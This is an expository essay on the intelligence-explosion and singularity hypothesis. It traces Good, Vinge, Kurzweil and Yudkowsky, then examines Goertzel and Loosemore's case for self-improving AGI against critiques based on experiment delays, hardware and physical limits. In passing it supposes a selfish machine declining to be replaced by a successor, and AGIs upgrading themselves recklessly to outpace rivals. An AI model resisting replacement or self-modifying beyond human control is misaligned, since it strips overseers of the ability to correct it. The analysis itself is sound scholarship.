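# The Intelligence Explosion and the Singularity Hypothesis: The Case Made by Ben Goertzel and Other Proponents

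## What the hypothesis says and who first proposed it

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that once machines can design better machines, their abilities will rise quickly to a level far beyond human intelligence and control. Proponents call that rise an *intelligence explosion*. They expect it to lead to a period they call *the singularity*, in which technology changes too fast for humans to keep up with or control. For most of the idea's history, only a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists advanced it, but people who run AI companies now repeat it in interviews. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, one of its most persistent advocates, has spent decades arguing for it and trying to build a machine that would set off an intelligence explosion.

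### Good's argument

The standard form of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician. Good broke codes at Bletchley Park, was a friend of Alan Turing and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, an article from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. In 1965 Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Much of the paper concerns the brain, because Good thought that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The famous part takes up only a few sentences, and in plain steps it runs like this:

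1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, until human intelligence is left far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often omit that condition when quoting him. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, included it when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but the version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends just before it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build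 the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The first three steps are close to true by definition, since a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. The argument depends mainly on the last step, because a series of machines can keep improving forever without passing a certain level if the gains shrink fast enough. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no reason in that passage to expect the gains to stay large enough.

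Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the institute where Goertzel later directed research, stated the missing condition by analogy with nuclear fission. Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that an explosion happens if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were one half, ten improvements would lead to five more, those five to two or three, and the process would die out at about twenty in all. Good's definitions don't establish whether real research meets this condition. In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast Good's thesis as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence and called the matter an open problem in the title of the closing section.

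Good had been working towards the 1965 version for some years. Turing had already warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do and leave the species feeling "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). That passage doesn't mention machines designing better machines, but Good (1959) described this in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, which predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good expected that people would then no longer need to work, and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race.

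Good (1962) gave the most concrete version three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. The builders would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good's guess for the date was 1978. A footnote defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that has ever occurred in any science, a much more modest meaning than later writers have given the word.

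Good also raised two objections that are still raised today. The first was that a selfish machine might not replace itself with a better successor. Good's answer was to let the machine improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. The second was that machines might reach a ceiling. They might become extremely useful for looking things up, translating, and writing music and poetry at great speed, while most of their output looked uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but this was a guess rather than an argument. The editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a very good artificial intelligence.

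### Three claims under one name

Good used the word "explosion". "Singularity" comes from mathematics, where, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, it marks a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quotes the remark and adds that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term, which is too generous given Ulam's recollection, but Vinge did tie the word to machines cleverer than people.

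Vinge presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. It lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" along with their users, a person and a computer could become so closely linked that together they count as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain. Vinge expected one of these to happen between 2005 and 2030. He argued by analogy that the change would be sudden. Animals solve new problems at about the speed of natural selection, whereas humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals.

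The essay was distinctive for its claim about prediction. Vinge called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said science-fiction writers felt this first, when they tried to extrapolate honestly and found an opaque wall across the future. Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence that people often conflate. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a different and better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined speeding up a dog's mind until it had lived a thousand years, and doubted that the dog would reach a single human insight.

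Unusually for this literature, the essay also describes what people would see if the singularity were not coming. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would become conscious.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) made a third claim, that the rate of technological progress doubles about every decade because each generation of tools helps make the next. He calculated that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He treated superhuman machines as one milestone in an acceleration that began with the first living cells, not as its cause. In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) also expected people to merge with their machines, so that humans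 would not be left behind in the way Good described.

Kurzweil wrote that the curve becomes nearly vertical but that the growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". A quantity that doubles every ten years, for example, has a finite value at every date. In a *finite-time singularity*, the curve rises without limit as a fixed date approaches. This happens if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because infinitely many doublings then fit in before that date. Some models of self-improvement have this mathematical property, but the historical event that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted does not depend on it.

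A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Kurzweil, for example, accepts that technology is accelerating but rejects Vinge's claim that we can't foresee what life will be like after the singularity. He predicts that people will then spend most of their time in virtual reality and that most of civilisation's intelligence will no longer be biological.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the three ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong ones. For example, someone might predict computer power in 2099 by extending today's curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If Vinge is right, nobody can make that prediction, whereas Good's idea implies that progress would be faster than the curve predicts, because the new minds would speed up the research that produces it. A century of steadily improving computers supports Kurzweil's view but shows little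 about whether Good's feedback loop would occur.

Public use of the word "singularity" has become very loose. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that humanity was now in the singularity, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Singularity* (2026). By December he was saying that humanity was "on the eve" of it, according to International Business Times' *Humanity Is 'On The Eve Of The Singularity', Altman Predicts* (2026). These statements contradict each other at face value, though they may use the word in different senses. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) took an intermediate position, saying that a threshold had "clearly been crossed" after a run of AI-assisted proofs in November, but that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. This is an important difference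 from Good's loop, in which the machines do that work themselves.

### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Good's argument starts with a machine far more intelligent than any human. Most later versions start with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. People disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. In their joint case for an intelligence explosion, Goertzel and the researcher Richard Loosemore require a system that matches the best human experts. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about the company's model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man specified a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 62.7% on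 ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between steps. The organisation behind the puzzles warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

*Superintelligence* is an intellect far more capable than any human in nearly every field, roughly what Good called an ultraintelligent machine. The proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. This loop can run through laboratories and factories as well as through a single program rewriting its own code. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design and chip production respectively. Software has the shortest delays because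 a new model only has to be trained, while chip production has the longest because it requires building factories.

Those delays affect how fast AI would rise from human level to superintelligence, a transition called the *takeoff*. A *hard takeoff* takes days to months, and a *soft takeoff* takes years to decades. Vinge leaned towards a hard takeoff, and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the first awakening. Kurzweil allowed roughly fifteen years between human-level AI and machine intelligence that vastly exceeds the human kind, which is a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff is distinct from recursive self-improvement, because self-improvement could go slowly and human engineers could in principle produce a sudden jump without it.

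### Ben Goertzel

Goertzel took a doctorate in mathematics and taught at several universities before founding the New York AI company Webmind. A speaker profile by the conference Rise of AI lists him as Webmind's chief technology officer and later as chief executive of a second AI firm, Novamente. By 2008 he was also director of research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Ben Goertzel* (2008). He did more than anyone to spread the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) but did not invent it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recounts looking for a less provocative title than "Real AI" for a book of research papers, which came out in 2005. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", but Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland,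 turned out to have used the phrase before either of them. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel complained that the term lacked "a certain pizazz". He has helped to run the annual AGI conferences since 2008, chairs the society behind them, and heads SingularityNET, a project to distribute AI services over blockchains.

### What the evidence has to settle

The fourth of Good's steps does not follow from the first three. The loop might speed up, or it might fade as each improvement becomes harder to find than the last. If it speeds up, it has to stop somewhere, and a great deal depends on where. A limit just above the best human researchers would produce what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, meaning many fast and tireless experts, rather than a mind as far above humans as humans are above dogs. The pace matters too, because an explosion that has to wait for new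 chip factories leaves governments years to react, while one that needs only software might not.

Good's 1965 paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so the hypothesis came with a reason to build from the start. Vinge gave another reason, arguing that any country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. Goertzel, Altman and Huang all lead organisations that stand to attract money or customers if people believe the explosion is near. That does not make them wrong, but their announcements deserve less weight than measurements that people without a stake can check.

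## Goertzel and Loosemore's argument that nothing would stop an intelligence explosion

In their March 2011 essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Goertzel and Richard Loosemore try to justify the last step of Good's argument. They assume that someone has built an AGI able to do AI research, consider what might keep it from improving itself, and conclude that none of these obstacles would hold it back for long. The essay became a chapter of an academic book in 2012.

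The list came from the futurist Anders Sandberg. After a workshop on intelligence explosions, he remarked on how confident some people there had been about the speed of self-improvement, though they disagreed about whether it would be fast or slow. He asked the Extropy list, an email forum for futurists, which limit mattered most, and suggested seven: economic growth, the availability of investment, the need to gather information by experiment, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

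Sandberg added that many more were possible, and the list does leave out an important one, Yudkowsky's condition that each improvement must lead to more than one other. An AGI could have all the money, chips and bandwidth it wanted and still find each improvement harder to make than the last. Software complexity is the closest item on the list to this problem, and it gets one of the shortest replies.

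### The prerequisite and the definition

Loosemore and Goertzel name one absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion, an AGI smart enough to understand its own design. They think the meaning of the term "AGI" implies this ability. An AGI has every kind of intelligence that humans have, and at least some humans will understand how it works, so it should too. They exclude an AGI that is only good enough to be a household servant, because it couldn't work in a research laboratory and progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply humans can think. They say the explosion begins when a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". They leave aside whether anyone can build such a machine.

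Goertzel and Loosemore define an "explosion" modestly, as a rise in general intelligence from the human level, which they call 1H, to somewhere between 100H and 1,000H. They admit that no precise measure of intelligence extends beyond the human range, so they describe the result in two ways. The first is by the rate of discovery. In a 1,000H world, a machine with a school-leaver's knowledge of physics could arrive at relativity within a day. (This is slightly generous, since a day at that speed contains less than three years of thought, and Einstein took about nine years to get from leaving school to special relativity.) The second is by the gap in ability, with machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches.

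A mind could fit one of those two descriptions without fitting the other. Vinge's fast-thinking dog never reaches a human insight, and a human mind running 1,000 times faster might never reach an intelligence as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's. Most of Loosemore and Goertzel's replies defend a gain in speed. They acknowledge that improving the quality of thought looks harder and may run into fundamental limits that nobody understands yet.

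They also don't require the rise to be fast. They say even a climb to 1,000H over a century would be "an explosion of sorts", because humans would have created minds that create greater minds. A thousandfold rise over a century means doubling every ten years, or growing about 7% a year, with no acceleration. Most people who write about the singularity hypothesis mean something far more dramatic. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), cites Loosemore and Goertzel's target of 100 to 1,000 times human level as typical of proponents, but takes the hypothesis to require a long period of accelerating growth. A reader could accept all of Loosemore and Goertzel's replies and still expect governments to have decades to prepare.

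### Money

The first two limits on Sandberg's list are economic, and Loosemore and Goertzel treat them together. Once a working AGI existed, or looked close, they expected governments to spend heavily on it for fear of being beaten by a rival, as the United States did with the Apollo programme. An AGI that could improve its own code could also improve everyone else's, so software companies, banks and armies would pay for it as well. AGI projects would then determine the economy's growth rate instead of being limited by it.

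Goertzel and Loosemore were less sure about the period before AGI. Investors showed little interest in the field in 2011, and the two considered whether that lack of interest might last forever, so that nobody built a convincing prototype. They thought such a "permanent winter" was too unstable to be believable, but admitted that they were biased as AGI researchers.

This reply has held up better than any of the others. In June 2026 Goertzel debated the subject with the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, and could point to trillion-dollar companies focusing on AGI and governments writing policies for it. The money came before anyone had built AGI. But the essay doesn't discuss how much progress each extra dollar buys.

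### Slow experiments

An AGI would have to run experiments to improve itself. Moving onto faster chips, for instance, would require a hardware laboratory, where some of the work might be slow. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that extra intelligence doesn't always speed things up, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month, and that nobody can tell in advance which experiments it won't speed up. Even when an experiment seems to require slowly growing a silicon crystal, a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from a tiny, quick experiment instead. They also expect AGI to advance nanotechnology, which would make many slow processes faster.

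Loosemore and Goertzel's main reply, however, is that if experiments were already running as fast as physics permits, science would have reached limits on both talent and the speed of experiments at the same moment, which they find implausible. Companies complain that good research staff are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. If the number of scientists doubled, they argue, some of the newcomers would invent faster ways to experiment, so the real limit must be higher.

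This shows that there is some room for improvement, but not that there is room for a hundredfold improvement, the minimum their definition requires. Experiments can also become the limit without any coincidence. Research alternates between thinking and waiting for results, so even if the thinking shrinks to almost nothing, the waiting remains. A shortage of scientists today is good evidence that a few more would help, but poor evidence about what happens when thinking becomes a thousand times faster.

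Take a project that lasts 1,000 days, of which 900 go on thinking and 100 on waiting for processes that nobody can speed up. An AGI that thinks 1,000 times faster gets through the 900 days of thinking in 0.9 of a day. The waiting still takes 100 days, so the project takes 100.9 days in all, and research has become about 10 times faster. If the waiting makes up only 1% of the original time, or ten days, the project takes 10.99 days and the speed-up is about 91. In general, if a fraction *f* of the time is fixed and the rest goes *s* times faster, then

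overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

and the answer never exceeds 1/*f*, however large *s* becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Thorstad applies the same rule to algorithms, in which a single slow component can hold up all the others. For thinking that is 1,000 times faster to make research even 100 times faster, which is the bottom of Loosemore and Goertzel's range, the fixed share has to be below about 0.9%.

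The best reply on their behalf is that the fixed share could shrink. If the AGI also found ways to run the slow experiments ten times faster, the 100 days of waiting would become ten, and the whole project would go about 92 times faster. But the outcome then depends almost entirely on how far an AGI could speed up physical work, which the argument about coincidence was meant to settle. Loosemore and Goertzel come close to admitting this near the end, when they make their most striking claim, that an AGI at 1,000H might well bring the next thousand years of science and technology in a single year. They add in brackets that this assumes the speed of physical experiments, the limit they had argued against, doesn't become a significant factor.

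The experience of people who make physical things also conflicts with the claim that companies never blame nature for slow progress. George Hotz, whose company comma sells a device about as complex as a phone, used to expect a hard takeoff. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), writing as geohot, he describes suppliers who ship the wrong part, components that fail at random after twenty minutes, and chips that warp in the oven. He says that human speed generally isn't what limits this kind of work, and that a chip takes three months to make. This is one engineer's experience with hardware. In mathematics there may be almost nothing to wait for. AI research is somewhere in between, because much of the waiting is for training runs to finish, a constraint that economists have since tried to measure.

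### Software complexity and the fallback to faster hardware

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that an AGI that found its own software too complicated to improve could develop faster hardware instead. If it found a way to run 1,000 times faster, it would think 1,000 times faster, which would already be an explosion by their definition. They expect an AGI to be a better programmer than a human, because it could connect directly to programming tools and to programs that check code for errors. But they say their case doesn't depend on this, since "we can always fall back to arguments based on clock speed", the number of steps a chip takes each second.

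They rely on it again when they discuss bandwidth and the speed of light, so much of their argument depends on it. One difficulty is that it replaces a software problem with a physical one. Someone has to design, manufacture and test the faster chips, which brings back the slow experiments. If each generation of chips doubled the speed and took Hotz's three months to make, ten generations would give a speedup of about 1,000, and manufacturing alone would take two and a half years. That is still very fast by the essay's generous standard, but it rules out a takeoff within weeks.

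Readers made a related objection in the thread *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. One pointed out that the AGI would have to invent the faster hardware using only the intelligence it already had, which human engineers do now, and nobody calls that an explosion. More thinking time would help an AGI read the existing literature, but it wouldn't produce new data. Another noted that chip design involves problems, such as finding the shortest route through a large set of points, that no known method can solve quickly as they grow. If those problems get harder faster than the chips improve, each generation of hardware will give less help in designing the next.

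A third objection in the thread would apply to both hardware and software. Useful improvements might be so rare among the possible changes that no search, however intelligent, could find them reliably enough to keep the loop going. Loosemore and Goertzel don't consider this possibility. Faster chips would only partly answer it, because they would speed up the search without making useful improvements more common.

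Clock speed is also less dependable than Loosemore and Goertzel suggest when they call faster hardware "more mundane and reliable" than better thinking. The clock speeds of ordinary processors had stopped rising quickly by the mid-2000s, largely because faster chips overheat, and manufacturers turned to putting more processors side by side. Thorstad lists heat among the obstacles to further progress, along with the cost of new factories and transistors that are already only about ten atoms across. Extra processors can run more AIs, or larger ones, but they don't automatically make a single AI think faster.

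Their confidence comes mainly from comparing chips with brains. Neurons signal to each other about once a millisecond, so ordinary electronics could run a brain-like AGI much faster if its parts initially worked at that pace. But the first AGI will presumably run on chips that already switch billions of times a second. If it needs all that speed just to keep up with a human researcher, it will already be using most of silicon's advantage over neurons.

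### Hardware, and why copying an expert matters

The more hardware the first AGI needs, the fewer copies of it people can run. Loosemore and Goertzel thought that with a massive effort the world could build perhaps hundreds of top-class supercomputers, but probably not a million in a couple of years. If the first AGI needed such a supercomputer, the explosion would start slowly and speed up as hardware became cheaper, partly because the AGIs would be working on better hardware. If it ran on modest equipment, the explosion would start at full speed.

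The number of copies matters because human experts cannot be copied. It takes decades to turn a child into a leading scientist, and when the scientist dies, the next one has to start again. An AGI would only have to learn a field once. Its owners could then copy the trained system onto every suitable computer they had, so a speciality with fifty leading experts might have fifty thousand the following week. If those experts then found ways to run the AGI on less hardware, the same computers could run even more of them. Copying is the least speculative mechanism in the essay, since AI companies already train a model once and run many copies of it.

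The physicist David Deutsch has objected that AI is nothing special because "we already have billions of humans". *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong page that collects such objections, replies that digital minds would also be faster, easier to copy and better at coordinating their goals. Deutsch is right that a large number of minds doesn't produce an explosion by itself. But few of those billions can do AI research, and their ability can't be copied as an AI's could.

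A better objection comes from Sandberg's own work. Sandberg and Carl Shulman, who was then at the Singularity Institute, argued in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten years. Some steps in research have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many people are working. The same would be true of extra copies of an AGI. Faster copies would spend less time thinking between steps, but they wouldn't speed up the experiments.

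Sandberg and Shulman also worked out how the size of the first machine depends on when it arrives. If AGI comes early, its builders will probably need about the largest computer they can afford. They will have little computing power left for copies, so the explosion can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If AGI comes late, because the necessary ideas took a long time to find, hardware will have improved well beyond what one AGI needs. This surplus, which they call a *hardware overhang*, would let people run many copies at once. They concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. Loosemore and Goertzel agree that scarce hardware would slow the start, but they think feedback would eventually produce an explosion either way.

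### Bandwidth, the speed of light and quantum computing

Bandwidth, the rate at which information can move, might limit communication between AGIs or within a single one. Loosemore and Goertzel aren't worried about the first case because research divides into many separate problems, so AGIs would be unlikely to sit idle waiting for a free channel. They take the second case more seriously. If every item in an AGI's working memory had to connect to every other, ten times as many items would need about a hundred times as many connections, which could restrict the depth of its thought. They again answer that the AGI's speed could rise by several orders of magnitude before it reached this limit.

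The same answer applies to light-speed delays, and here the arithmetic clearly supports it. If a machine worked 1,000 times faster than the brain, each millisecond between neural signals would become a microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a computer the size of a large building would have no serious difficulty. Loosemore and Goertzel also repeat their argument about coincidence. The speed of light could block any improvement on the brain only if the limit set by light happened to be at the same level as the limit set by the brain's cells, so that silicon could do no better than neurons.

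The argument is much stronger for signal speed than it was for experiments, because both limits are known. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, and light is about three million times faster. Nobody has comparable figures for how fast an experiment could possibly be done.

The speed of light does become a problem for much larger machines. In the 1990s Goertzel and Yudkowsky talked about a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. Light would take nearly half a second to cross a machine as wide as Jupiter, a very long delay for a fast mind. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviewed the physical limits on such objects, including heat, density and communication. These limits don't matter much for a rise to 1,000H.

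Loosemore and Goertzel add an objection that wasn't on Sandberg's list: human-level intelligence might need a quantum computer. They reply that there is no evidence that the brain computes this way, and that the relevant quantum effects have not been found in anything as large and wet as a brain. Even if the brain did rely on them, there might be another way to get the same results. If there weren't, the explosion would only be delayed until engineers built suitable quantum computers, which they were already trying to do. Loosemore and Goertzel dismiss more exotic proposals, such as Roger Penrose's idea that thought depends on quantum gravity, as speculation with no basis in current science. The objection bears mainly on whether people can build an AGI at all, which the essay takes for granted.

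Before the list, Loosemore and Goertzel warned that the smallest and least expected factor might determine the speed, and that people should be wary of firm conclusions. After it, they made a big jump, writing that the likelihood of an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt". Even if each of their seven replies had a 90% chance of being right, and the replies were independent, the chance that all seven were right would be only about 48%. The replies aren't independent, because several of them rely on faster hardware, so they would mostly succeed or fail together depending on whether that fallback is sound.

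### Peter Bishop's comment

The book version appeared with a critical comment by Peter Bishop, a professional futurist who said he would leave the technical details to others. His comment examines the assumptions in Loosemore and Goertzel (2012), beginning with the prerequisite that an AGI understand its own design. Bishop asked why it should, since humans have general intelligence and don't understand theirs. Loosemore and Goertzel assumed that the AGI's human builders would understand its design. Bishop replied that they might not, because the AGI might be a large neural network, which learns from examples and contains no readable program that explains its judgements.

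This was a good point in 2012 and is a better one now, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks that their makers only partly understand. Bishop went too far in calling it "literally impossible" to understand such a network, since researchers can now trace some of what happens inside one. But the objection weakens the case for an explosion less than it seems to, because companies regularly improve models they don't fully understand by changing the data, the training method or the size of the network and seeing what works. An AGI could do the same. The explosion requires a machine that can do an AI researcher's job, which is where Loosemore and Goertzel say it begins, and that job may not require self-understanding. The drawback for their argument is that trial and error takes many experiments.

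Bishop also questioned whether a single machine would set off the explosion, when a team of AGIs seemed more likely. This hardly counts against the essay, which itself relies on communities of copied experts. Finally, he objected that Goertzel and Loosemore never say how fast growth must be to count as explosive. History offers only one presumed case of one intelligence creating another, and it took humans some 50,000 years. He called it "quite a stretch" to go from that to a hundredfold rise in a short time. He thought further development was probable but that no one could know whether it would be explosive, and he compared the whole debate to asking how many angels can stand on the head of a pin.

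The 50,000 years are weak evidence because they measure how long humans took to build a thinking machine, not how long such a machine would take to build another. Anna Salamon and Nick Bostrom made this point in an abstract for the same book project, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011). They wrote that technology takes years or decades to improve today, but that this doesn't guarantee innovation will stay so slow once digital intelligence exists. Bishop's underlying complaint still stands, because the essay doesn't estimate how fast an AGI would improve.

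### Room above human intelligence

An intelligence explosion also requires that intelligence can rise well above the human level. Good had only guessed that it could, but Goertzel thinks the question is hardly worth debating. In the debate with Shapira, he recalled that perhaps a tenth of the people on the Extropy list in the 1990s, including himself and Yudkowsky, found it obvious that humans are nowhere near the maximum possible intelligence. He gives two reasons for this view.

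One argument that intelligence can exceed the human level comes from physics. The calculated limit on how much information a given amount of matter and energy could store and process is many orders of magnitude above what a brain manages. The other argument is that evolution doesn't optimise things to the limit. Cheetahs are very fast, but nobody thinks they are the fastest runners that physics allows. Goertzel sees no reason why humans should have evolved to be as intelligent as possible, and he attributes the belief that they did to people's attachment to being the smartest creatures on the planet.

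Salamon and Bostrom make a more persuasive version of the evolutionary argument. Humans were the first species intelligent enough to create a technological civilisation. If that ability appears at some threshold of intelligence, the first species to cross it is likely to be only just above it. It would therefore be surprising if humans were close to the highest intelligence possible.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill put rough numbers on the physical argument. They measure the remaining room for progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as extra computing power. For chips, they start from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If a typical calculation involves about ten erasures,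 a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, roughly three million times as many as today's chips, which do about 10¹³. The present way of making chips leaves room for only about a 200-fold improvement. Making more chips could add another factor of 100,000 before the supply of solar energy on Earth ran short.

Software has the most room to improve, but the estimate for it is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues suppose that a human brain does about 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning. They guessed, before GPT-6 existed, that training it would take 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many. If each of GPT-6's calculations were as useful as one of the brain's, software could become at least 100,000 times more efficient by matching the brain. They add between four and twelve orders of magnitude to this, because people learn from a small amount of poor material and because evolution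 designed the brain by blind search. The midpoint of that range brings the total to 13 orders of magnitude, a factor of ten trillion. The three describe their note as rough and say they are less confident in it than in their other work.

Even if these figures are wrong by a factor of a billion, there is theoretically room for a thousandfold rise. But they measure calculation, and nobody knows how much intelligence extra calculation would produce. Goertzel draws comparisons with animals, which machines have far exceeded in speed. The size of that gap depends on what engineers can do as well as what physics permits. The land-speed record, which a jet-powered car set in 1997, is only about eleven times a cheetah's top speed, although rockets go much faster. A high limit also doesn't imply that anyone will approach it quickly.

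### From AGI to superintelligence within months

Goertzel has become more specific about speed since the 2011 essay. In that essay, he and Loosemore imagined that the first AGI might take five years to double its intelligence if it needed unusual and expensive hardware, or two months if it ran on ordinary computers and open-source software, but they didn't choose between the two. In the 2026 debate, he said he would expect "a massive capability increase within six to 12 months" of human-level AGI.

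Goertzel's account has two stages. First, the AGI rewrites its own software to use its existing computers ten or a hundred times more efficiently. He thinks this is plausible because current AI systems are already good at mathematics and programming, and because ordinary software is far from optimal. He suggests that a superhuman programmer would find Linux very wasteful. Then the AGI makes fairly small changes to how factories produce chips, so that the chips suit AGI better. This adds a further gain of about a hundred times over another year or two. Multiplied together, the gains come to between 1,000 and 10,000 times in roughly one and a half to three years.

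This reverses the order he and Loosemore proposed in 2011, when they thought that faster hardware was probably the quickest route and that software could be left alone if it proved too hard to improve. Now software comes first, so the early months no longer depend on new chips. That removes the weakest part of the earlier argument, but it leaves no fallback if the AGI finds its software hard to improve, because it would then have to wait for the factories. Goertzel also treats efficiency as intelligence. An AGI that runs 100 times more efficiently can have 100 times as many copies or think up to 100 times faster, but this doesn't make it better at having ideas.

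Goertzel's estimates of the gap between human-level and superhuman AI seem to have shortened over the years, though by less than the headline figures suggest. In 2011 he was already sketching a paper called *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis*. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, he wrote that the gap between human-level AI and a singularity would be "significantly less than" the 16 years Kurzweil had predicted. In 2024 he told a conference that radically superhuman AGI could follow human-level AGI "within a few years", as Al-Sibai reported in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. His 2026 estimate of six to twelve months was for a "significantly superhuman" machine, and he allowed another year or two for a "way superhuman" one, which is not far from his 2024 estimate.

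The only reason Goertzel gave for expecting months rather than a week is that the AGI might be cautious. He said that even if he could stick a soldering iron in his head and upgrade his own brain, he would go slowly for fear of damaging it. He made a similar remark in 2024. He didn't mention experiments either time, although an AGI that rewrites itself has to test each new version to see whether it is better. He also thinks the caution could disappear if rival powers each had an AGI, because each machine might have to upgrade itself faster than the other to stay ahead.

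## The argument in premises, and what philosophers and AI researchers object

Goertzel expects a superhuman machine within months of human-level AI because he assumes that each gain in intelligence makes the next one possible. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to state that assumption exactly in *The Singularity* (2010). He turned Good's argument into a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

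### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. What he calls AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence, or AI++, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. (The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that Chalmers refused to define these terms in a talk. The published definitions are rough, but they exist.) The argument runs:

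1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Every line is qualified by "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages and decisions not to go ahead. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers claims far less about speed than Goertzel does. The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because average IQ scores were already rising by three points a decade and culture was advancing too. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers pointed out that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points. That might produce AI+ levels of intelligence, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a human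 and a mouse.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which lets him set aside whether such a machine would be conscious.

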